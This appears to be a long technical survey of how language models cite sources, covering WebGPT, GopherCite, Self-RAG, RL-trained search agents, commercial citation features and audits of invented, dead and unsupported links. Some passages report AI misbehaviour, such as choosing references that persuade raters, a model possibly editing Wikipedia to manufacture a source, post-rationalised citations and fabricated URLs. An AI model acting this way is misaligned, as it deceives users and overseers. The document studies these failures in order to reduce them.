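References were central to WebGPT because they made the answers easier to judge. Contractors judged whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge, because researching whether it was true would have been slow and subjective. Even so, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only 73% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure rewards a model for picking references that persuade human evaluators, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. That question comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers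 to the test's questions were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. To counter selective quotation, the team suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

The WebGPT paper also warns that citations make an answer look authoritative. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but users might check its answers less and rely on them more.

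Live web access was another concern, because a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model happened to try it. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send queries and follow existing links. They argued that more capable models should meet a higher safety standard before getting web access, even during training.

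### GopherCite: the answer first, then an exact quote

DeepMind developed a similar system, GopherCite, at about the same time. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which has 280 billion parameters. Its search was simpler than WebGPT's because software sent the user's question to Google unchanged. The model then read passages of up to thousands of tokens from the resulting pages and wrote an answer, the source page's title and a supporting quote.

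While the model writes the quote, software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the source. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted the source word for word about 75% of the time after its initial training.

WebGPT collects quotes and then writes its answer from them. GopherCite writes the answer before the quote, much as LongCite and SelfCite write each statement before the numbers of the sentences it cites. Menick and colleagues do not claim that the quoted text is why GopherCite gave its answer.

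Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote was enough to verify it. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions, give or take six or seven points. On the factual questions, reference answers with evidence chosen by people scored 83.5%. GopherCite used a reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts, and taking the first attempt instead lowered its score on the factual questions from 80% to 50%.

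GopherCite could also decline questions based on the reward model's score. When it replied "I don't know" to the lowest-scoring 30% of questions, its success rate on the rest rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for ELI5. But the reward model received only the quote, without the surrounding document, so it could not detect when a quote was misleading out of context. GopherCite also did not become more truthful on TruthfulQA, since a quote from a work of fiction can fully support a false answer.

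### Self-RAG: a model that grades its own evidence

WebGPT and GopherCite relied on human judgments of finished answers. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model to judge each sentence as it writes, to address two problems with ordinary RAG. Ordinary RAG retrieves passages whether or not the question needs them, and it doesn't ensure that the answer agrees with them.

Self-RAG adds four kinds of reflection token to the model's vocabulary. The model outputs them as it does words, and software uses them to control the search and choose between sentences.

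| Reflection token | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would a search help with the next sentence? | Yes, no, or continue with the earlier passage |
| IsRel | Is the passage relevant to the request? | Relevant or irrelevant |
| IsSup | Does the passage support the sentence? | Fully, partially or not at all |
| IsUse | Is the response useful, whether or not it is factual? | 1 to 5 |

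#### How it writes an answer

1. The model reads the request and its answer so far, and predicts the Retrieve token.
2. If the value is "no", it writes the next sentence without a new search and grades its usefulness.
3. If the value is "yes", a separate search program fetches passages, usually five. The model processes them in parallel. For each one, it grades the passage's relevance, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and grades the candidate's support and usefulness.
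4. Software scores the candidates, keeps the best two, and continues the answer from each. At the end, it returns the version with the best score.

Each candidate comes from one retrieved passage, which becomes its citation. This keeps the citation simple but works poorly for sentences that need two sources.

A developer can make searches more or less frequent by setting a threshold δ. The system searches when

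p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks. For the test that required citations, they set it to 0, so the system always searched.

#### Scoring two passages

The score for a candidate sentence y written from passage d is

score = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + 1.0 × s_rel + 1.0 × s_sup + 0.5 × s_use

The first term is the probability that the model would write the sentence, given the request x, the passage and the answer so far. The others come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens:

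- s_rel is the probability of "relevant".
- s_sup is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported".
- s_use is an average in which the grades 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the lawyer asks how much notice her company must give to end a supplier's contract, and the search returns two passages. Passage A is the contract's termination clause, which requires 60 days' notice. Passage B is from a purchasing guide, which says that supplier contracts allow early termination on written notice, without giving a period. Given passage B, the model supplies a period from memory and writes "30 days". The probabilities in this example are invented.

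| | Passage A: "60 days' notice" | Passage B: "30 days' notice" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Full, partial and no support | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Support score | 0.80 + 0.075 = 0.875 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Usefulness score, halved | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Total | 2.55 | 2.025 |

The system chooses the first sentence and cites passage A. Without the support score, the totals would be 1.675 and 1.775, and the system would give the lawyer the wrong answer and cite the purchasing guide.

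Developers can change the weights without retraining the model. To prioritize evidence, they can increase the weight on support or discard every sentence that the model grades as unsupported.

#### The same model writes and grades

The model that wrote the second sentence also gave it its support score of 0.25. If the model had misread the purchasing guide and given the sentence 0.95 instead, the sentence's total would have been 2.725, and it would have ranked first. No second model or person checks the score while the system is answering. A model that misreads a passage when writing may well misread it the same way when scoring.

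To train Self-RAG, Asai and colleagues first had GPT-4 grade thousands of examples, including 11,181 for support. They used the results to train a critic, a version of the open model Llama-2-7B. The critic added reflection tokens to about 146,000 training examples, with retrieved passages inserted where it predicted they would help. The final model learned from these examples to write both the text and the tokens, so it doesn't need the critic when it answers questions.

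Some evidence suggests that the grades are reasonable. The critic's grades for support matched GPT-4's in 93.5% of test cases. The researchers agreed with GPT-4's grades in 90% of the cases they checked, but they checked only 20. In another small study, human annotators mostly agreed with the final model's own grades for relevance and support.

#### Results on ASQA

Asai and colleagues tested citations on ASQA, the part of the ALCE benchmark made up of ambiguous factual questions. They gave every system the same five passages for each question and measured correctness as the share of expected short answers that appeared in the response.

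| System, with retrieval | Citation precision | Citation recall | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on the same requests and answers | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 34.8 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 19.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 |

Self-RAG's citations were far better than those of the other open models, but its answers were not more correct. The 7B version scored one point lower on correctness than the fine-tuned Llama model, which was trained on the same requests and answers but without passages or reflection tokens. Self-RAG 13B had higher citation precision than ChatGPT but lower citation recall, and their F1 scores were almost equal (70.8 for Self-RAG and 70.4 for ChatGPT).

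Self-grading probably explains only part of Self-RAG's lead over the other open models. The Llama and Alpaca baselines did not receive Self-RAG's training with passages included, so their low scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task. Self-RAG's training data also included 3,897 examples from ASQA itself.

The ablations, in which the team removed one part of the system at a time, show more clearly what helped. They used smaller training sets of 50,000 examples and three tests: ASQA, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) and PubHealth (claims about public health).

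- Training without retrieved passages, or with a passage but no reflection tokens, caused a large drop on all three tests.
- Always using only the top search result caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA.
- Removing the support grade from the score made the results on ASQA worse.

Giving more weight in Self-RAG to whether sources support the text raised citation precision but made the writing less fluent. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent text often contains more claims that its citations don't fully support.

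Only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers on two sets of questions were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models tested. This suggests that Self-RAG relied less on what it had learned in training, although an answer can appear in a passage without the model having used it.

Later work has matched Self-RAG's answers without specially training the answering model. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) improved the search by adding alternative phrasings, such as "alma mater" for "educated at". On questions about rarely mentioned facts, an ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model then gave the exact answer 58.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for Self-RAG. However, a stronger OpenAI model had first summarised the passages for the Llama model.

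### Search agents trained on final answers

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations, and Self-RAG needed thousands of grades from GPT-4. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that high-quality demonstrations are hard to collect on a large scale, and describes reinforcement learning as an alternative. The model tries to answer questions with known answers, and a program checks the results. Training then makes successful attempts more likely, so the model can learn to search without demonstrations.

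#### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) applied this method to small open models in the Qwen2.5 family. The model is instructed to reason first and then, if it lacks information, to write a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, software runs the query on a copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text. The model continues from there and can search again or give a final answer, up to a limit on the number of turns. Unlike WebGPT, it keeps its earlier reasoning and search results in the context window.

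The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 with two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO is the easier to follow. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

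Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the two successful attempts and −1 for the others. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failures less likely.

The reward applies to the whole attempt. Two successful attempts both get +1, even if one found the answer in a passage and the other found nothing useful in its searches and answered from memory.

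Search-R1, like Self-RAG, leaves retrieved passages out of the training loss because the model didn't write them. Excluding them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. Models from the same family scored 30.4% with ordinary RAG at that size. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 27.0% with ordinary RAG and 32.5% with Search-R1 training. The 7B model also searched more often as training went on.

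#### ReSearch and R-Search

*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a very similar method in the same month, and *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed in June. The methods differ mainly in their rewards.

| System | Training questions | Reward | Record of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Exact match with the known answer | None |
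| ReSearch | MuSiQue | Word overlap with the known answer; 0.1 for correct format if there is no overlap | None |
| R-Search | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Word overlap, plus a reward for evidence and up to 0.4 for format | Extracts written before the answer |

Partial credit for word overlap gives a model some reward for a nearly correct answer. Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch on 19,938 questions from one dataset, and what it learned carried over to other datasets. Across four sets of questions that require several facts, the 7B model gave the exact answer 15.8 percentage points more often than the best prompt-based method they tested.

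All three systems kept WebGPT's most important idea, that the model writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results. They dropped the clicking and scrolling because their search tool returns passages directly. Search-R1 and ReSearch also dropped the quote command and don't instruct the model to cite sources.

That omission follows from the change in training. WebGPT had to supply references because human judges couldn't easily assess its answers without them. A program that compares a short answer with a known one doesn't need references, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the model supplies them.

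R-Search restored a version of the evidence step. Before answering, the model gathers all the potentially relevant information from its search results and is instructed to keep the original wording. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B, then tries to answer the question from those extracts. The evidence reward is higher the closer its answer is to the known answer. REFACT later used a similar test.

This check is weaker than WebGPT's because no software confirms that the extracts appear in the search results. A made-up sentence that stated the right answer could earn the full evidence reward. Llama might also be able to answer without the extracts, in which case even useless ones could score well.

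The evidence step improved the answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and its rewards, the 7B model's word-overlap score fell from 64.4 to 61.9 on HotpotQA and from 41.6 to 39.6 on MuSiQue, and the 3B model's fell from 72.6 to 66.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their 7B model had a smaller advantage over Search-R1, averaging 53.6 across all the tests, compared with 52.3 for the 7B version of Search-R1 trained on the same data.

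None of the three teams reported how faithful their models' citations were. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that this training did not make citations more faithful.

### Rewarding citations as well as answers

A model may draw on retrieved documents without citing them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on search results that another system had already used to write cited answers. Qwen3-4B's answers were fluent and clearly drew on the documents, but only 12 of 256 contained any citation. The other system's 256 answers all contained citations, with an average of 6.48 per answer.

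Deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports, are also hard to train because there is no single correct answer to compare a report with. Several teams instead use rubrics, which list what a good response to a particular question should contain, and have a second model score the response on each item. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. It also makes citing one of the model's four basic actions, alongside thinking, using a tool and answering.

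*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes citations in the rubric. It breaks a complicated question into simple steps. The agent must support each step with a correct citation, and the steps must connect to the final answer. Suppose the lawyer asks for the notice period in a contract with the company that bought her old supplier. An agent that guessed the period correctly would get a smaller reward than one that also identified the buyer, found the contract and cited a source for each fact. Training combined this reward with the usual one for a correct answer. These agents consistently outperformed those trained on final answers alone, and they took fewer shortcuts.

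*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives citations their own share of the reward:

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search

If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a report whose citations score 0 can still get 0.8 overall. The rubric has the largest weight because it provides the main guidance on content. A developer who cared most about dependable citations might choose different weights.

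These rewards depend on whether a citation supports its claim, which doesn't show that the agent used the source. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) comes closer to rewarding use. It rewards steps that depend on the retrieved evidence, while keeping the reward for a correct answer. It measures this dependence by scoring the agent's output with the evidence hidden, much as SelfCite removes cited text. This adds computation to training, which the researchers hope to reduce.

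Another weakness of these agents is how they choose sources. WebGPT's contractors rated the trustworthiness of the references an answer relied on, but a program that checks only the final answer does not. According to *EchoSpec* (2026), the way search agents are trained lets copies of a claim mislead them and makes them less likely to decline to answer when evidence is missing. Its remedy is to train agents on altered document collections, including some where the original evidence has been deleted and the correct response is to decline.

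To a user, commercial search assistants and deep research products work much like WebGPT. They search, read pages and write an answer with links. Their developers publish less about training than the academic teams do, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward, if any, depends on citations. Many of these products link to a whole page without identifying the passage. In 2022, Menick and colleagues criticised this design in LaMDA, a Google chatbot that supported its answers with only a web address and left users to find the evidence themselves.

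## What does each approach guarantee about a citation?

A numbered sentence in a contract and a link to a web page both look like evidence, but software can check much more about the numbered sentence. Even there, it can't check everything a reader would want to know. Five properties matter:

1. The pointer leads to a real place. The contract has a sentence 211, or the web address opens a page.
2. The quotation is verbatim.
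3. The passage supports the claim.
4. The model relied on the passage when it made the claim.
5. The source is true and complete. The contract is the one in force, for example, and no later amendment changes the clause.

The properties are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to ensure. A citation can have a harder property but lack an easier one. For example, a slightly misquoted passage may still support the claim.

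| Property | Context-only citation | Retrieval from a fixed collection | Retrieval from the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pointer | By construction, if software checks the pointer | By construction, if software checks the pointer | By construction only if software limits addresses to pages the search found, and only until the page changes or vanishes |
| Verbatim quotation | By construction, if software copies the text | By construction, if software copies the text | By construction if software copies the text from the page; open if the model writes it |
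| Support | More likely with training | More likely with training, if the search finds the right passage | More likely with training, if the search finds the right page |
| Reliance | Open | Open | Open |
| True and complete source | Open, but the user chose the source | Open, but someone controls the collection | Open |

### Pointers and quotations in a fixed collection

Suppose the lawyer's contract has 640 sentences and the model cites sentences 211–212. Software checks that both numbers are between 1 and 640 and in the right order, then copies the two sentences from its own copy of the contract. It would reject a citation to sentence 2110. These steps require no judgement about meaning. They work because the software has a complete list of valid pointers before the model starts writing.

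A search of a fixed collection can work the same way. If the search returns ten passages from the archive of 50,000 contracts, the software accepts citations only to those ten. Anthropic lets developers pass their own search results to Claude as blocks of text that it can cite. The developer must label each block with a source, such as a web address or a file name. If that label is wrong, the citation will still lead to the right block but give the reader the wrong source.

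In the experiments in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, models that wrote quotations themselves often produced text that differed from the source by a few tokens. Such differences can matter in a contract, where changing one token can turn "may" into "must". Constrained decoding prevents them. Alternatively, the model can write freely, and software can then look for the passage that most resembles the quotation.

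A wrong sentence number passes the check as long as that sentence exists, so a citation to sentence 311 instead of 211 passes but doesn't help the reader. The positions also apply only to the version of the document that the model received. If the lawyer adds a paragraph at the top of her contract, every character position after it shifts.

A verbatim quotation matches the text that software extracted from the file, which may differ from the printed page. One of the worked examples in Anthropic's cookbook for developers quotes a research paper PDF in which "self-improvement" is split across two lines. The extracted text has an invisible control character in place of the hyphen, so the quotation reads "selfimprovement". That error is harmless, but extraction errors in a table of prices could be serious.

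### What Anthropic has promised

An older version of Anthropic's documentation for the Citations feature said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents" because software extracts the quoted text. The current version omits this sentence but still describes the same process, in which software turns Claude's output into quoted text and locations, so the deletion is weak evidence that anything has changed. The cookbook also says that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't provide.

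In the field-extraction example in its current documentation, Anthropic states that it doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for each field. This is compatible with the older promise, which covered only the citations that Claude gives. A developer who extracts notice periods from 500 contracts can expect the citations that come back to point to real text, but some contracts may come back with no citation or no notice period.

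The cookbook has an example of an uncited statement in an ordinary answer. A customer who has just ordered from a fictional pet shop asks for the tracking number. Claude says the number will arrive by email, with two citations to the shop's help pages. It then adds, without a citation, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. The inference is reasonable, but the shop's documents don't establish it, and the reader has to notice that the citation is missing.

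The current page also says that citations return "the exact passages that support each claim". Software can ensure that the passages are exact, but whether they support the claim depends on which sentences Claude chooses, and the page describes no step that checks this. The older version reported that, in Anthropic's evaluations, the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes, but it gave no figures.

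### Why web citations can lose even a real pointer

A web search system can also have a list of valid pointers if it accepts only addresses that its search returned. WebGPT went further and accepted quotations only from the page it had open. But if a system lets the model write addresses as ordinary text, the model can write them from memory. Web addresses follow patterns, often with a publisher's domain, a date and a few words from the headline, so a model can produce a plausible address for a page that never existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that research agents may also blend the addresses of several pages they have read.

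Commercial chatbots occasionally cite web addresses that their searches didn't return. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 5% of the addresses cited by ChatGPT and by Claude were not in the recorded search results, compared with 0.4% for Grok. DeepSeek's records attach citations only to search results, so such cases can't appear in them. Among ChatGPT's models, the share ranged from 12.5% for an early model to zero for GPT-5 Instant, with 7.3% for GPT-4o and 2.5% for the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2.

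An address from memory can still be correct. Of the ChatGPT addresses that didn't come from a search, 89% opened a page, and Wikipedia was by far the most common site.

Real pages also disappear, and no check at the time of writing can prevent this. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which more than 70% of the web links in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the original material. They also cite a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible.

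Google's search feature for developers cites web pages without marking the supporting passage, so users have to find it themselves. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* says the answer comes with a separate list of web sources and a record of which parts of the answer go with which source. The character positions in this record mark a stretch of the answer, whereas those in Anthropic's feature for citing supplied documents mark a stretch of the source.

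Google doesn't guarantee that an answer will come with sources. Google Cloud warns that the record of sources may be missing, for instance when the sources aren't very relevant, and Firebase's *Grounding with Google Search*, Google's guide for app developers, notes that the model may not search at all. The links in Firebase's sample answer are Google addresses labelled with the publishers' domains, such as uefa.com, so a reader who follows one needs both Google's link and the publisher's page to work.

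### The April 2026 study of invented and dead links

Rao and colleagues set out to measure how many cited web addresses work, and how many of the broken ones ever existed. They used two sets of questions:

- DRBench has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. The team analysed existing answers from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents and eight were models with web search. By the study's per-model counts, the answers contained about 23,000 addresses.
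- ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The team put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and collected 168,021 addresses.

Software requested each address and, if the request failed, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The team called an address "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none. They did not count pages that refused access to automated visitors, since most of these open normally for people.

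On DRBench, between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the archive. These are six of the ten systems:

| System | Failed | Failed, never archived | Failed, archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
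| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The split between the last two columns suggests that links fail for different reasons. A system whose dead links were once real pages probably found them in an outdated search index, and needs a fresher one. None of the failed links from the four OpenAI models with ordinary search had an archived page, which is consistent with the models writing addresses from memory. That pattern is based on only about 110 failed links in total, and Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the systems to confirm the cause.

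They also conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. The difference may therefore reflect Gemini's agent more than deep research in general.

On ExpertQA, 8.2% of web addresses failed, with rates by field ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. The addresses came from the parts of each provider's output that list search results and sources, so some failures may reflect the search index rather than anything the model wrote.

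#### Does a missing archive copy mean the address was invented?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out addresses they couldn't classify. They also acknowledge an error that raises the rates, since a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated once it goes offline.

The chat histories suggest that this second error is common. Amani and colleagues used a similar archive test, restricted to pages that the server reported as missing. The test labelled as hallucinated 2.0% of the addresses that ChatGPT had taken from search results and 1.0% of those from elsewhere. Of ChatGPT's 3,277 "hallucinated" addresses, 3,190 had come from search, so the model had not made them up. Some of these conversations are years old, which gave pages more time to vanish, but the label still does not prove that the model invented an address.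 The 3% to 13% in the April study probably includes some real pages too.

#### Letting the model check its links

Rao and colleagues also built a program, urlhealth, that reports whether a link is live, dead but archived, probably invented, or impossible to classify. They gave it to three models for 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so that the models could check their links and replace the bad ones before finishing each answer.

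| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad. Between 10% and 20% of the three larger models' links still could not be classified. When the team opened a sample of such unclassified links from the earlier ExpertQA answers in a real browser, 89% were on working sites, though many were behind paywalls or on sites that blocked automated visitors.

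A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. A model told that its link is dead may replace it with any working page on the same topic, and the experiment did not test whether the replacements supported the claims. Rao and colleagues suggest preventing the problem earlier by allowing models to cite only pages they have visited.

### The Tow Center's test in 2025

An earlier test gave much worse results. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, and it published the findings the next month in CJR as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned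 the original article in its first three results.

The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken URLs, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Other links worked but led to the wrong place. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage, and several tools cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News.

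The researchers ran each query once and warned that the task might not reflect normal use. It was a hard test for invented links because it asked for the address of one particular article, and a tool that failed to find it could report the failure or invent an address. Most tools rarely reported the failure. In the chat histories that Amani and colleagues studied, by contrast, only 5 of the 1,943 addresses that Grok cited from its search results led to missing pages with no archived copy. The tasks and measures differ too much to show how much Grok has improved, but the 2025 figures are no guide to everyday use now.

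### Support, reliance and truth

Software can't guarantee the other three properties by copying text or checking a list. Whether a passage supports a claim depends on what the passage means. Training makes support more likely, and a second model can check for it, but that model can also be wrong. A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that at least 94% of links worked for each of 11 commercial models, but only 39% to 77% of the claims matched the page.

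Neither approach guarantees that the model relied on the passage it cites. Post-rationalisation, where the model finds a citation for an answer it has already produced, is as easy with a sentence number as with a web address. Private documents offer some indirect evidence of reliance. If an answer correctly gives an unusual notice period of 73 days from an unpublished contract, the model almost certainly read it there, but it could have given a standard 30 days without using the contract.

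Neither approach guarantees that the source is true, as Menick and colleagues found with GopherCite. Completeness is a little easier with supplied documents. For example, a model given a whole contract also receives any exception in a later clause, while a search may return the main clause without the exception.

### What a reader can check

A lawyer who supplied a contract can open it at the cited sentence and read the surrounding clause. She also knows where the file came from and can find out whether anyone has amended it. A colleague without access to the contract can check none of this, however precise the citation is. If the lawyer passes the answer on, she should include the version of the contract that the model read.

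Anyone can check a web citation, as long as the page stays up and isn't behind a paywall. If the link is dead, the Wayback Machine may have a copy. If the page opens but the claim isn't there, the page may have changed since the model read it, and an archived copy from around that date can show whether the claim was there. Readers who expect to need the evidence later can save the page when they first read it.

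Web citations are harder to check automatically because many sites block software. For *Verified Misguidance* (2026), researchers followed sites' rules for automated visitors and could retrieve only 58.3% of the 396,670 different URLs cited by ten search models. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, where a person with a browser can often still read the page.

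## How often do cited passages support the claims?

Published rates of support vary widely, even for products from the same company. In a 2024 test of Google's Gemini, citations fully supported 15% of the sentences. In a 2026 test of the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results, citations supported 89% of the claims. The two tests also differed in their questions, judges and definitions of "supported".

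### Web search

In an early audit in 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge answers from four generative search engines, which search the web and write a response with citations. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, cite these figures to explain why ordinary search engines still appeal to people who want to verify what they read.

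#### Ten models on expert questions

*Verified Misguidance* covers far more answers and much newer models. The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and home repair. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put all 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, giving no instructions on how to cite. They could evaluate 761,495 of the resulting citations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the cited part of each answer with the web page and chose one of five labels.

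| Label | What it means | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The answer overstates what the page says | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page says the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content but not this claim | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is nowhere on the page | 24.5% |

The study's main failure rate, 30.6%, combines the last two rows. It leaves out overstated and contradicted claims. With those included, 38.8% of citations lack full support. Three people labelled 200 examples to check GPT-4o mini's judgments, and its label matched the majority label in 90.5% of them.

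Failure rates differed widely between companies. The study also rated whether each type of source suited its subject. For example, a personal blog was acceptable for cooking but not for medicine.

| Company | Failed on support | Unsuitable source | Text treated as the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% | Up to two sentences from a block returned by the API |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% | Last two sentences before the citation |
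| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% | Up to two sentences from a block returned by the API |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% | Last two sentences before the citation |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% | Last two sentences before the citation |

OpenAI's models chose the most suitable sources but had the highest rate of citations that did not support the claim. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate but often cited blogs, so a well-supported claim may still come from a poor source.

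The last column gives reason to doubt the exact ranking. A citation placed after two sentences may apply only to the second, and it can fail if the judge takes the first as the main claim. Anthropic's 12.9% may also be a poor measure of how faithfully Claude writes. The study lists "cited_text" as the unit for Anthropic, but in Anthropic's API that field holds words quoted from the source, not words from Claude's answer. If the researchers used it as the claim, they compared each source with itself. The description of the method is too brief to tell whether they did.

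Some of the differences must be real, because they occur between models that went through the same procedure. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on 18.0% of its citations, and its standard model failed on 34.1%. But reasoning made little difference for xAI's models, and larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones from the same company.

The researchers describe all their rates as lower bounds because they couldn't download many forum posts and blogs. That makes sense for suitability, since those sources often score badly, but it is less convincing for support, because a model may report a forum post as accurately as any other page. They also kept at most the first 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim that appeared further down would have looked fabricated.

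A modest failure rate per citation can still affect most answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations and averaged 12.7 citations per answer. If every answer had that many and each citation failed independently, the share of answers with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 83%

In the measured sample, 62.9% of answers had at least one citation that didn't support its claim. Answers vary in how many citations they have, and the failures probably cluster in certain answers. Both of these lower the share of answers affected.

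#### Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a much lower failure rate. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They used Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, to split the overviews into short factual claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited.

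Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page contained the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other. One overview, for example, stated that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews.

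Part of the 11.0% comes from pages that the researchers did not or could not read properly. They didn't download social media or video pages, which made up about 14% of the citations. Of the claims marked as contradicted or missing, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the 11.0% would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48.2% of claims appeared to have support.

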